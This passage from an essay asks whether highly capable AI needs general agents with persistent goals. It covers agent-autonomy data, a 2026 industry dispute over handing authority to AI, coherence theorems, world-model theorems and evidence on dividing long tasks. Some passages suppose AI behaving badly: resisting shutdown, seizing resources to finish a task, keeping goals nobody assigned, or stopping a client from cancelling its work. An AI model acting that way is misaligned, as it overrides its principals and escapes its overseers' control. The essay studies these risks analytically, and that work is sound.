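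A person working with a more capable AI can still contribute a preference. Advanced chess has a fixed aim, so an AI that judges moves better could take over completely. But a company's directors may have to decide whether to accept lower profits to keep a factory open, and a better forecast can't settle how much they ought to care about keeping it open. An AI might learn to predict their answer so well that they stop giving it. They could still keep the power to replace the AI when they change their minds, and keeping that power would take very little of their time.

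The goal in Ngo's scenario is assigned, but owners who had also handed over the running of the company might find it hard to regain control.

### How much people approve now

Agents have spread quickly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents, 24 of which developers had released or substantially upgraded in 2024 and 2025. It used a scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) that describes the user's role, which goes from operator at level 1 through collaborator, consultant and approver to only an observer at level 5.

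Chat assistants usually work at autonomy levels 1 to 3, and agents that operate a web browser at levels 4 and 5. Businesses set up their agents at level 1 or 2, but the agents then often run at levels 3 to 5, starting work when an email arrives or a database changes. Some coding agents ask before they edit files or run commands, while some browser agents ask only before steps such as logging in or paying. Staufer and colleagues found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents, even though these agents run by themselves. The index included only agents that reached at least level 2, so these figures don't measure how much AI use is autonomous overall.

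Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring how much people approve, though only for the company's own models. The researchers used Claude, Anthropic's model, to classify nearly a million actions by agents that customers had built on it. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and only 0.8% seemed irreversible. The 73% is an upper limit on approval, because Claude sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, and people can be involved without approving the action. Human involvement fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex. The researchers suggest that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, which is what Gwern's argument predicts.

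Claude Code is a coding agent that asks permission for each action unless the user changes the setting. New users let it run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching for trouble. This suggests that competition can reduce step-by-step approval long before it removes oversight.

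Software accounted for nearly half of the actions in the larger sample, and it may be an unusually favourable case because people can test a program before they rely on it. Agents also become harder to monitor as they work for longer. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

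The figures end in early 2026, and agents have spread further since. Anthropic later reported that the share of projects with signs of coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, had more than doubled since late 2025.

### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, AI companies disagreed publicly about what to hand over to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They reasoned that refusing becomes irrational or even unethical once AI is demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases or preventing disasters. According to Mills, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February interview that people would want AI to take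 over decisions that lives and safety depend on, though society would need time to adapt. Mills also reported his view that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions.

Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

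Amodei answered the same day. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reported that he called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He thought the report had blurred the difference between an AI that governs society and one that completes a whole task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, quoted him as saying that more AI agency in such tasks was "clearly desirable in many cases". He would slow or stop some automation, including AI that develops more powerful AI without enough supervision. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans such as "AI should be just a tool" while doing nothing different in their products.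 Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reported that Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with that criticism. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that keeping people in control is a reason to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also wrote that commercial competition drives progress and helps prevent a concentration of power.

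The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Both sell agents that do long tasks, and both say publicly that AI shouldn't govern. Amodei's distinction is similar to Drexler's division between tactical and strategic decisions, and it has a similar problem. An AI that designs a cancer drug from start to finish has to decide what to do when the best compound fails in month fourteen, a choice that people made in Drexler's version of the programme. If companies automate enough tasks this way, AI will make many decisions even though nobody proposed that it should govern.

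Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry already expect this. In a Harvard lecture that he later adapted as the essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026), he urged the audience to reject this "silent consensus", as he calls it. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reported him as saying that people share it because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. That is essentially the argument from competition, which doesn't need anyone to want the result. But a shared feeling of inevitability is weak evidence that the outcome will happen, and it may help bring it about if it persuades people not to resist.

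### Who would pay for persistent goals

There is now clear demand for agents that carry out assigned goals, as Gwern predicted. It doesn't follow that anyone wants agents with persistent goals. A client who cancels the drug programme in month six wants the agent to stop ordering tests, and an agent that carried on would be a worse product. Staufer and colleagues make a similar distinction in a footnote, using "autonomy" to mean automation without a human in the loop, not independent volition.

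There are exceptions, because the person who uses a system is often not the person who profits from it. Gwern suspects that even Google Maps, Karnofsky's model of a tool, is a "secret agent". He reasons that Google constantly tests changes on its users and keeps those that increase traffic and advertising revenue. If so, the service as a whole pursues a goal that drivers did not set and cannot change by asking for a different route. He also cites a YouTube researcher who said that reinforcement learning let the site lead viewers "toward a different state" instead of recommending what was familiar. These goals are persistent only from the user's point of view, since the companies assign them and can change them.

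Developers also want systems to keep some tendencies even when a user instructs them otherwise. Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight, and this training would serve no purpose if any user could override it with an instruction. Such a tendency is closer to a limit on how a system pursues its goals than to a separate goal, but it still means that the market rewards some kinds of persistence.

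Competition could also spread persistent goals that nobody asked for. If training left an agent with such a goal, and the agent worked slightly better or cost slightly less than its rivals, buyers who judged it by its work would choose it. They would have no reason to notice the goal until they gave an instruction that conflicted with it.

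## What the theorems on rationality and world models prove

A proof that any highly competent system must have persistent goals would apply to every system anyone could build, regardless of changes in training methods or markets. People have drawn conclusions like this from theorems about consistent choice. Newer theorems concern what a competent agent must know about its environment.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

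Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is about preferences between *lotteries*, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. The preferences have to meet four conditions, or axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any lotteries X and Y, the agent likes X at least as much as Y, or Y at least as much as X.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
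- *Independence*: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X (and otherwise Z) to the same chance p of Y (and otherwise Z).
- *Continuity*: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and another is worse.

An agent meets all four if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, Σ p(x)u(x), where the sum runs over the outcomes x.

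Suppose an agent in the drug programme prefers an excellent compound to a mediocre one, and a mediocre one to none. Let u(excellent) = 1 and u(none) = 0. If the agent finds a mediocre compound as good as a 60% chance of an excellent one and otherwise none, then u(mediocre) = 0.6, and the agent will turn down a 50% chance of an excellent compound to keep a mediocre one. The 0.6 summarises the agent's choices. The theorem doesn't imply that the agent contains any such number or is trying to increase it.

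### From money pumps to utility maximisers

A *money pump* is a series of trades that takes money from an agent with inconsistent preferences and gives it nothing in return. Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay $1 for any swap it likes. It starts with A and $100. A trader offers it C for A, then B for C, then A for B, and the agent pays each time. It ends the round with A and $97. After 33 rounds it has A and $1. No utility function over the three items fits these preferences, just as none fits the three services' circular votes on research plans.

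The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, traces the use of such arguments in AI safety to a 2007 paper by the researcher Steve Omohundro. Thornley reconstructs the argument as follows:

1. Theorems show that an agent that doesn't act like an expected-utility maximiser is liable to follow a *dominated* strategy, one that is worse than some alternative in a way the agent cares about and better in no way.
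2. Sufficiently advanced AI won't follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently advanced AI will act like an expected-utility maximiser.

People then usually add that such a maximiser will look goal-directed, gather resources and resist shutdown. Yudkowsky supported the second step by arguing that strong enough optimisation would remove any waste that humans could easily spot.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility function

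Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that the conclusion rules out no behaviour at all. Take any system and write down its complete history h*, meaning everything that it observes and does. Then define

u(h) = 1 if h = h*, and u(h) = 0 for every other history.

Any system maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to the history that actually occurs and 0 to every other. If chance affects what happens, the function can instead assign 1 to every history in which each action is the one the system's own rule would choose, so the system scores 1 with certainty. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function of this kind as well as a chess champion does.

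*comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed* argues that maximising a utility function doesn't make a system goal-directed, because all behaviour maximises some utility function but not all behaviour is goal-directed. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* draws the same conclusion.

Even the victim of the money pump could be coherent in this sense. Someone who pays $3 to ride a merry-go-round ends up where they started, but nobody has exploited them, because they wanted the ride. The three trades are wasteful only if the agent cares about what it ends up with and not how it got there. The theorem doesn't restrict preferences in this way, so deriving dangerous behaviour from it requires adding a restriction.

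Shah also considered a world without chance, in which an AI could predict everything exactly. The theorem would then require little more than a consistent ranking of outcomes. It would be very strange if a plan to take over the world followed from that requirement.

Drexler points out that a translation service can meet the axioms without having preferences about the future of the world. Suppose the service's utility is 1 for an excellent translation delivered by five o'clock, 0.7 for a clumsy one delivered by then, and 0 for anything else. Nothing that happens after five o'clock affects its utility.

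In a discussion of his comments on Drexler's model, Ngo asked what such a service would do if it could seize more resources to complete its task. Seizing them would make it unsafe, but it wouldn't be maximising its utility if it held back. A commenter who defended services accepted that it would seize them, but hoped that there would be no productive way to do so before the deadline. That hope is plausible for a translation due in an hour, but much less so for a two-year drug programme.

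### The best case for the coherence argument

Coherence arguments work better as predictions of how systems will change than as proofs of what they must be like. Grace (2021) defends the weaker, predictive claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

Suppose an agent running the drug programme pays $2 million in March to raise the chance of success by one percentage point, then refuses in June to pay $1 million for another point. If it had skipped the first purchase and made the second, it would have had the same chance of success and an extra million dollars. Its developers would want to correct this, and a capable agent might notice it without help. Each correction makes the agent better at turning money into chances of success, so it increasingly resembles an agent whose goal is to obtain the compound.

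Defenders have a similar answer to the twitching robot. Developers usually train systems by grading results, and a system that went round in circles for the sake of it would get poor grades. Such training could well remove preferences for strange histories and leave preferences about outcomes. I find this a convincing reason to expect systems to become efficient at their tasks, but it depends on how systems are graded in training, which isn't part of the theorem.

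The pressure also applies only within a single task. A driverless taxi that goes back and forth between town and the airport all day burns fuel and ends up where it started, but it is doing its job well because each trip serves a different passenger.

### Agents with incomplete preferences

Thornley disputes the first step of the argument. He reviewed the results cited as coherence theorems and found that none proves it. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, Leonard Savage, and Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey link axioms to utility functions but don't involve dominated strategies. "Dutch book" arguments concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

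Completeness is the axiom that matters most here. An agent can lack a preference between two things because it is indifferent, or because it has what Thornley calls a *preferential gap*. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever pot gets an extra dollar. But someone with a preferential gap between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when a dollar is added to the egg. No utility function can represent this gap, because if the two utilities were unequal the person would already prefer one option, and if they were equal the extra dollar would create a preference.

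Gaps also expose an agent to a money pump. Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. The agent prefers A to A− but has a gap between B and each of them. It can take A now, or give up A and then choose between B and A−. Its preferences permit it to give up A and then choose A−, which would leave it a dollar worse off than if it had taken A.

Thornley's remedy is a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option the agent has already turned down. After giving up A, the agent then chooses B and loses nothing it cares about.

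He also proves that the policy never forces an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee the choices ahead. Suppose the agent turned down X and must now choose between Y, which is worse than X, and Z, which is worse than Y. The policy rules out Y, and by transitivity Z is worse than X too. An agent that looked ahead would therefore have taken X in the first place.

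The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has a stronger money-pump argument for completeness, but it assumes that a rational choice depends only on the options still available. An AI that remembers what it turned down can violate that assumption without losing anything. Gustafsson's arguments for the other three axioms assume completeness, so they don't apply to an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

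Critics replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly, and one challenged him to describe a powerful and useful system with incomplete preferences. They also pointed out that an AI that violates an axiom only in a case that never arises could be just as dangerous. These replies somewhat weaken the claim in his title, but they don't repair the first step. Incomplete preferences might even be useful. Thornley has since proposed them as a way to stop agents from resisting shutdown, since an agent with a gap between finishing a project and being shut down need not give up even something small to avoid the shutdown.

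### What a general agent must know

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) start from an agent's competence instead of axioms about its preferences. They prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a *world model*, which here means the probability of each next state of the environment, given the current state and the agent's action.

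Their environment has a finite number of states, all visible to the agent. Its probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The simplest goals are to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. A goal of depth n is a sequence of up to n of these, and a goal can also offer alternatives, such as repairing a machine or finding an engineer. The agent is a rule that takes in a goal and the history so far and gives an action. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

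P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds)

where δ is its maximum failure rate relative to the best agent.

Richens and colleagues recover an agent's world model by giving it goals that work like bets. Suppose a laboratory robot can run a test that comes out positive with probability p, and an observer wants to learn p from the robot's behaviour. The observer gives the robot a goal it can meet in two ways. It can press the left button and then get at most r positive results in 20 tests, or press the right button and then get more than r. The robot can't change the odds after pressing a button, so a perfect robot presses the button for the more likely outcome.

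If p is 0.35, the chance of at most 6 positives is about 42%, and the chance of at most 7 is about 60%. The robot therefore presses right for every r up to 6 and left from 7 onwards. The observer sees the switch at 7 and estimates p as 7/20, or 0.35, without running any tests. Repeating this for every combination of state, action and next state gives the whole model.

An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which makes the estimate p̂ less accurate. The error is at most

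|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For p = 0.35 and an agent that succeeds at least half as often as the best one, this bound is about 0.095 at depth 101 and 0.0095 at depth 10,001. So even a fairly unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it can handle very long sequences of goals. The guarantee is much weaker for rare events, relative to their probability. If p is 0.001, the bound at depth 101 is about 0.006, six times p, so the agent might know very little about rare disasters.

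The result doesn't extend to agents whose goals all concern the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that the behaviour of such an agent, even a perfect one, need not reveal anything about the probabilities. The agent may only need to know which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and their errors shrank with depth at about the rate the theorem predicts.

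### Extensions in 2026

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the full state of their environment. The extended theorem requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin between the two buttons would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but its choices would reveal nothing about the environment. Cifuentes also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, goals with only two alternative sequences are enough, and that the error then shrinks roughly as (log n)/n.

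In the proof of the result for hidden states, the agent chooses its bet and then moves at random until it has made enough attempts, and it may succeed without ever learning that it has. Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick, as any agent in a two-year drug programme would.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that an agent performs well on average. If one side of a bet wins 80% of the time and the agent's success rate is within 5% of the best possible, it can choose the wrong side at most about 6.7% of the time. Agents that do well on many such bets must distinguish the situations that call for different choices. Nayebi emphasises that what an agent must represent depends on its tasks, because no theorem can show that an agent must make a distinction its goals never test.

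Some of these results do require the agent to retain information. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that can reach the same visible state in two environments that call for different actions. For example, if a sensor reads 40 in two laboratories, but the right response is to heat the sample in one and cool it in the other, a nearly optimal agent must remember which laboratory it is in. Nayebi similarly shows that agents facing changing conditions need lasting internal variables to track them, and compares these variables to emotions. But a memory of the conditions is information about the world that the agent can use for any goal, and in both papers the agent receives its goal or test from outside.

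Narrower competence requires less knowledge. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) proves that an agent that reliably achieves a particular set of aims must model the parts of the world those aims involve. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) observes that general agents are usually close to optimal only at certain critical steps, and gives guarantees for those steps. It also proves that no method based only on behaviour can guarantee errors that shrink faster than 1/n.

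For some bounded jobs, an explicit prediction may add nothing. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) considers an agent that has written several programs and must choose which one to run. The agent could choose directly or first predict what each program would do. The best direct method is at least as good as the best method that predicts first, because a prediction made from the same inputs contains no new information about which program is better. Like Gwern's proof about agents and tools, this result compares only the best possible methods.

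These results fit Drexler's model quite well. A service that predicts liver damage needs information about livers, not about contract law. A collection of services that could handle any goal would need a full world model somewhere, but Richens and colleagues' theorem applies to any rule that turns goals into actions, whatever its internal structure. The rule could be a single network or a thousand services that take requests through one interface.

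### Why a persistent goal doesn't follow

Richens and colleagues compare their result with planning and *inverse reinforcement learning*. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a world model and behaviour. Their theorem recovers the world model from the behaviour and the goal. Because the goal is an input, the theorem can't show that the agent also has a goal nobody gave it.

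Their setting contains a counterexample to the claim that general competence logically requires a persistent goal. An agent could use the best way of achieving whichever goal it is instructed to pursue. It would have a failure rate of zero on every possible goal, but it would not keep any goal after its instruction changed.

The theorem doesn't rule out persistent goals either. Another agent could achieve every assigned goal and then spend its time acquiring computers. Its failure rate would also be zero, because the assigned goals place no conditions on what happens after they are achieved.

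The counterexample is limited by its mathematical setting, in which instructions come from outside the environment, so the agent cannot prevent new ones from arriving. In a real drug programme, the client is part of the world the agent acts on, so even an agent with only an assigned goal might be able to stop the client from cancelling the work.

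## Whether hard tasks can be divided into bounded jobs

The world-model theorem holds for both a single network and a set of services, so it doesn't show which would do better work. Drexler's model requires the services to do roughly as well as the single network. If a drug programme goes noticeably worse when people split it into bounded jobs, clients will prefer a system that handles the whole programme itself.

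In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), Richard Ngo argued that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak services are hard to combine into anything that can compete with a unified agent. A service that could run the whole drug programme would need most of the abilities that make people worry about general agents. It is much easier to trust a service that only predicts liver damage, but someone still has to use its predictions, the budget and the regulator's latest letter to decide what to do next.

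### Why some work may not divide well

Ngo used the essay he was writing as an example of a task that seems hard to divide. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind nearly the whole time. That impression came from conversations and reading, drew on a lot of background knowledge, and kept changing as he wrote. He couldn't see how several services would share the job of understanding those ideas, or how a service that understood them would work with another that wrote the essay, since the writing service would presumably need most of the same understanding.

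Ngo accepted that a capable system might have parts. He objected to requiring that people specify or even understand them, because nobody knows enough about how the best internal structures work. He noted that training one network on a whole job was already beating other approaches on fairly simple tasks. Such a network may divide the work internally in ways no engineer would have chosen. That wouldn't support Drexler's proposal, because each of his services has to do a specific, known task. Without that requirement, Ngo said, each lobe of the human brain could count as a service, and the combination would be unsafe in all the standard ways.

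Ngo also pointed out that people use mostly the same faculties for everything they do. A chemist relies on the same memory, language and judgement to read a paper, plan a test and argue with a supplier. If different services also need the same faculties, it would probably be more efficient to build those faculties once, in one system. The system would be better still if it could learn a new job as quickly as a person does, without retraining. Ngo thought such a system would no longer be a service but the sort of AGI that people usually worry about.

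Even good bounded services need something to combine them. Ngo imagined an overseer that developers train to assemble services for whatever task comes up. It would need a broad understanding of the world, superhuman planning ability and probably very long training episodes to learn to carry out and monitor complex plans. If it had goals, it could use all the other services to pursue them. Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services too, which again depends on whether its work can be divided.

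Ngo agreed with Drexler about the near future. He thought it plausible that AI services would replace people at most intellectually difficult jobs well before any single superhuman AGI existed. But he thought Drexler's model would become less accurate later, in the period that worried him most.

### Modular systems and systems with long-term goals

Rohin Shah, who summarised Drexler's report when it came out, separated two questions: whether advanced systems will be modular and transparent or opaque and integrated, and whether an integrated system will have the long-term goals that people fear. Shah expected modular systems to come first for any particular task and integrated ones to gradually replace them as computing power, data and model size grew, but Drexler disagreed.

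They disagreed less about long-term goals. Shah thought it reasonable to predict that even integrated systems would specialise in bounded tasks and wouldn't search widely for long-term plans, but he still worried that training might produce a system with a goal of its own.

Ngo's points about efficiency mainly concern the first of Shah's questions. If a single system runs drug programmes better than a team of services does, that is a reason to expect integrated systems, but it isn't evidence that the system will have goals that persist after the programme ends. Drexler could therefore be wrong about modularity and still be right that superb performance doesn't require a general agent with persistent goals.

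One critic asked Shah how anyone would build a service to predict how disruptive a new technology will be, with so few past cases to learn from. Shah admitted he couldn't really explain how. The critic suggested that a general-purpose reasoner might be able to make such predictions, but that it could then also replace many of the narrower services.

### One model behind many services

Foundation models are now fairly close to that general-purpose reasoner. They can attempt tasks with few examples of their own, which fills a gap in Drexler's collection of services. But they don't fit the picture many readers took from his 2019 report, that developers would train a separate system for each task and automation would spread slowly from the cheapest tasks to the most expensive.

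Cost explains why developers built general models instead of a separate system for each task. Suppose that training a system from scratch costs $100 million per task, while a foundation model costs $1 billion to train and $1 million to adapt to each task. For 100 tasks, the separate systems cost $10 billion and the foundation model costs $1.1 billion. Once the foundation model is trained, adding tasks is so cheap that automation could reach many occupations at almost the same time. But few companies can afford the initial $1 billion, and a flaw in one of their models can appear in every service that uses it.

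In 2023 Drexler acknowledged that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated in his report, which had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services. He still thought that his abstract model fitted well, because a single general technology was now providing translation, medical answers and computer code as distinct services, and its general abilities made it easier to specialise. In 2019 he had also argued that a general agent would be harder to build than a set of services, since it would have to do all their work internally. He said that this argument was significantly, though not decisively, undercut because one language model could acquire a broad range of functions.

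The claim that general ability would come from many separately trained specialists has failed. A clear example came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model solved an 80-year-old problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* describes it as a general-purpose reasoning model that OpenAI hadn't trained specifically for mathematics or for that problem.

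The claim that general competence doesn't require a general agent has held up better. The same model can translate a novel for one client and plan an experiment for another without pursuing any goal that connects the two jobs. Ngo was largely right about the technology, since developers built the shared faculties just once and the models pick up new tasks quickly. Whether such a model is still only a service depends on how people use it and on what it retained from training.

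### The arithmetic of long jobs

Dividing a task lets people check the work as it goes along. When one model has all the skills the task needs, this is a better reason to divide it than differences in skill. Dividing work by skill makes more sense when, for example, a translator knows no chemistry and a chemist knows no Portuguese.

Suppose a job has 1,000 steps, a model gets each step right with probability 0.999, and a single mistake ruins the result. The chance of finishing without a mistake is

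0.999^1,000 ≈ 0.37

Now suppose that three copies of the model attempt each step separately and the majority answer wins. The step goes wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a probability of about 0.000003. The chance of finishing is then

(1 − 0.000003)^1,000 ≈ 0.997

Voting at every step therefore triples the work, but it turns a job that usually fails into one that almost always succeeds. If three copies each did the whole job and voting happened only at the end, at least two would be perfect about 31% of the time, which is lower than one copy's success rate.

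The calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one copy doesn't make another copy more likely to make the same mistake. But an accuracy of 99.9% could mean that the model gets 999 of every 1,000 steps right every time and the other one wrong every time. All three copies would then agree on the wrong answer, and the job would always fail. Copies of one foundation model have the same training and may well make the same mistakes, so shared errors are a serious weakness in any plan to use them to check each other.

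### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach nearly to its limit. It uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading models that tried to produce the whole solution did well with up to five or six disks, but their success rate then fell to zero as disks were added.

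Meyerson and colleagues gave each call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, just one move to make. The prompt contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the new position. A program then collected answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and there is only one competing wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

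p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the vote is wrong about once in a billion steps, so it solves the whole puzzle about 99.9% of the time. A simple majority of three would solve it only about 4% of the time.

The system solved the puzzle without error. Meyerson and colleagues had also tried to keep errors independent by discarding any reply that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (short pieces of text). Long replies were often a sign of confusion, and roughly one in ten was wrong, compared with about one in a thousand shorter replies. Even so, some steps were unusually difficult for no obvious reason, and one needed 18 rounds of voting. If errors can cluster in a puzzle whose steps are all similar, they will probably cluster more in ordinary work.

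This is strong evidence that bounded parts can complete a very long task. Each call handled only one move, and a fixed program did all the coordination. But the Towers of Hanoi is about as easy to divide as a long task can be. Nothing unexpected happens, a short computer program can solve it, and every prompt included the strategy. Soares's argument is about long tasks for which nobody can write out the plan beforehand.

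Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight (coming up with a strategy) from execution (following it), and acknowledge that their main experiment tested only execution. They leave open whether some important problems can't be divided into easy steps, or whether finding the right division would take too much computation. In a preliminary experiment, agents proposed ways to split a problem in two and other agents voted on the proposals. This gave promising results for multiplying large numbers, although people have known how to divide that task for centuries.

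In the drug programme, this method would work much better for the laboratory tests than for deciding what to do when the best compound fails. That decision may have no single right answer, and if every copy believes the same mistaken theory of the disease, the vote will confirm that theory.

### Single agents against teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. To make the comparison fair, they kept the prompts, tools and computing budget the same. In the first kind of team, the agents worked alone and a final step joined their answers. In the second, a coordinator assigned and checked the work. In the third, all the agents discussed the task with each other. The fourth combined a coordinator with some discussion.

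The results depended heavily on the work:

| Work | Single agent's success rate | Best team's success rate | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9.2% |
| Common office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +5.6% |
| Command-line computer tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +1.7% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2.1% |
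| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39.1% |

Dividing the work lowered performance by only 0.3% on average across all tasks and kinds of team, but some individual effects were very large. The worst was a 70% drop on the Minecraft tasks, for teams whose members worked alone.

Financial analysis divides naturally. One agent can study a company's regulatory filings while another follows the news and a third looks at its operations, and a coordinator can combine what they find. The Minecraft tasks mostly consist of short chains of steps. A single agent made a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials into place and crafting it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the team spent much of its budget on messages.

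Ngo's worry about holistic tasks fits the Minecraft results well. A single agent keeps the whole history of its work, while a team has to compress that history into messages. If each handover in the drug programme preserved 95% of the relevant details, and the losses compounded, about 54% would remain after twelve handovers (0.95^12 ≈ 0.54). Shared laboratory records reduce the loss, but only for details that somebody wrote down.

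Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent's success rate was above about 45%, because the burden of coordinating outweighed its benefits. Their statistical model picked the best design for 87% of the cases held back for testing, but it explained only 37% of the variation in performance, so the 45% figure is only a rough guide. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks per configuration.

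Equal budgets are the right choice for measuring the effect of dividing the work, but they may understate what teams can achieve, because each team member had fewer steps than the single agent. A client who wants the best possible drug might be willing to pay for ten agents with a full budget each. There are still limits to what extra agents add. *The Mythical Man-Month* is a well-known book on why larger teams of programmers often work less efficiently, and *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports something similar for AI agents that build web applications. The tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents, then rose. This measures only token use, however, and a team that uses more tokens may still build a better application.

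Stronger models have come out since these comparisons. If the 45% rule holds for them, a single agent should increasingly be the better choice for the tasks in the table, and teams should be most useful on harder tasks that a single agent usually fails.

### Two ways of doing mathematics

OpenAI's mathematical results from autumn 2026 fit that pattern, although nobody designed them to test it. The company used a very large team on one of the most famous open problems in mathematics and single agents on thousands of less famous ones.

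The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Millennium Prize problem about them asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that on September 1 staff assigned groups of agents, all running on an unreleased model, to every open Millennium Prize problem and some easier ones. Agents could message others in their own group. For Navier–Stokes, some groups tried to prove that flows always stay smooth, and others that they can break down.

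A group of nearly 100 agents then solved one of the easier problems, a similar question about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff decided that Navier–Stokes was now the most promising target, moved agents from the other Millennium problems to it and gave them the new result. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, and later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to share each group's most useful ideas with the others. After 88 hours, a group of about 10,000 agents proved that a flow can break down under a smooth outside force. Another model took 17 more hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check it.

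The agents sent 2.7 million messages while working on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents sent them all, each sent about three an hour and wrote about 13 million tokens. That suggests long stretches of individual work with occasional communication, rather than a million tiny steps like those in the Towers of Hanoi. The announcement doesn't explain how the agents within the winning group divided the proof.

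People also supplied important parts of the result. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that the result relied heavily on the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's method of combining an infinite series of well-behaved flows into one that breaks down. The remaining difficulty was keeping the outside force smooth. OpenAI's staff chose the targets and decided when to move agents and share ideas, much as people make the strategic choices in Drexler's version of the drug programme.

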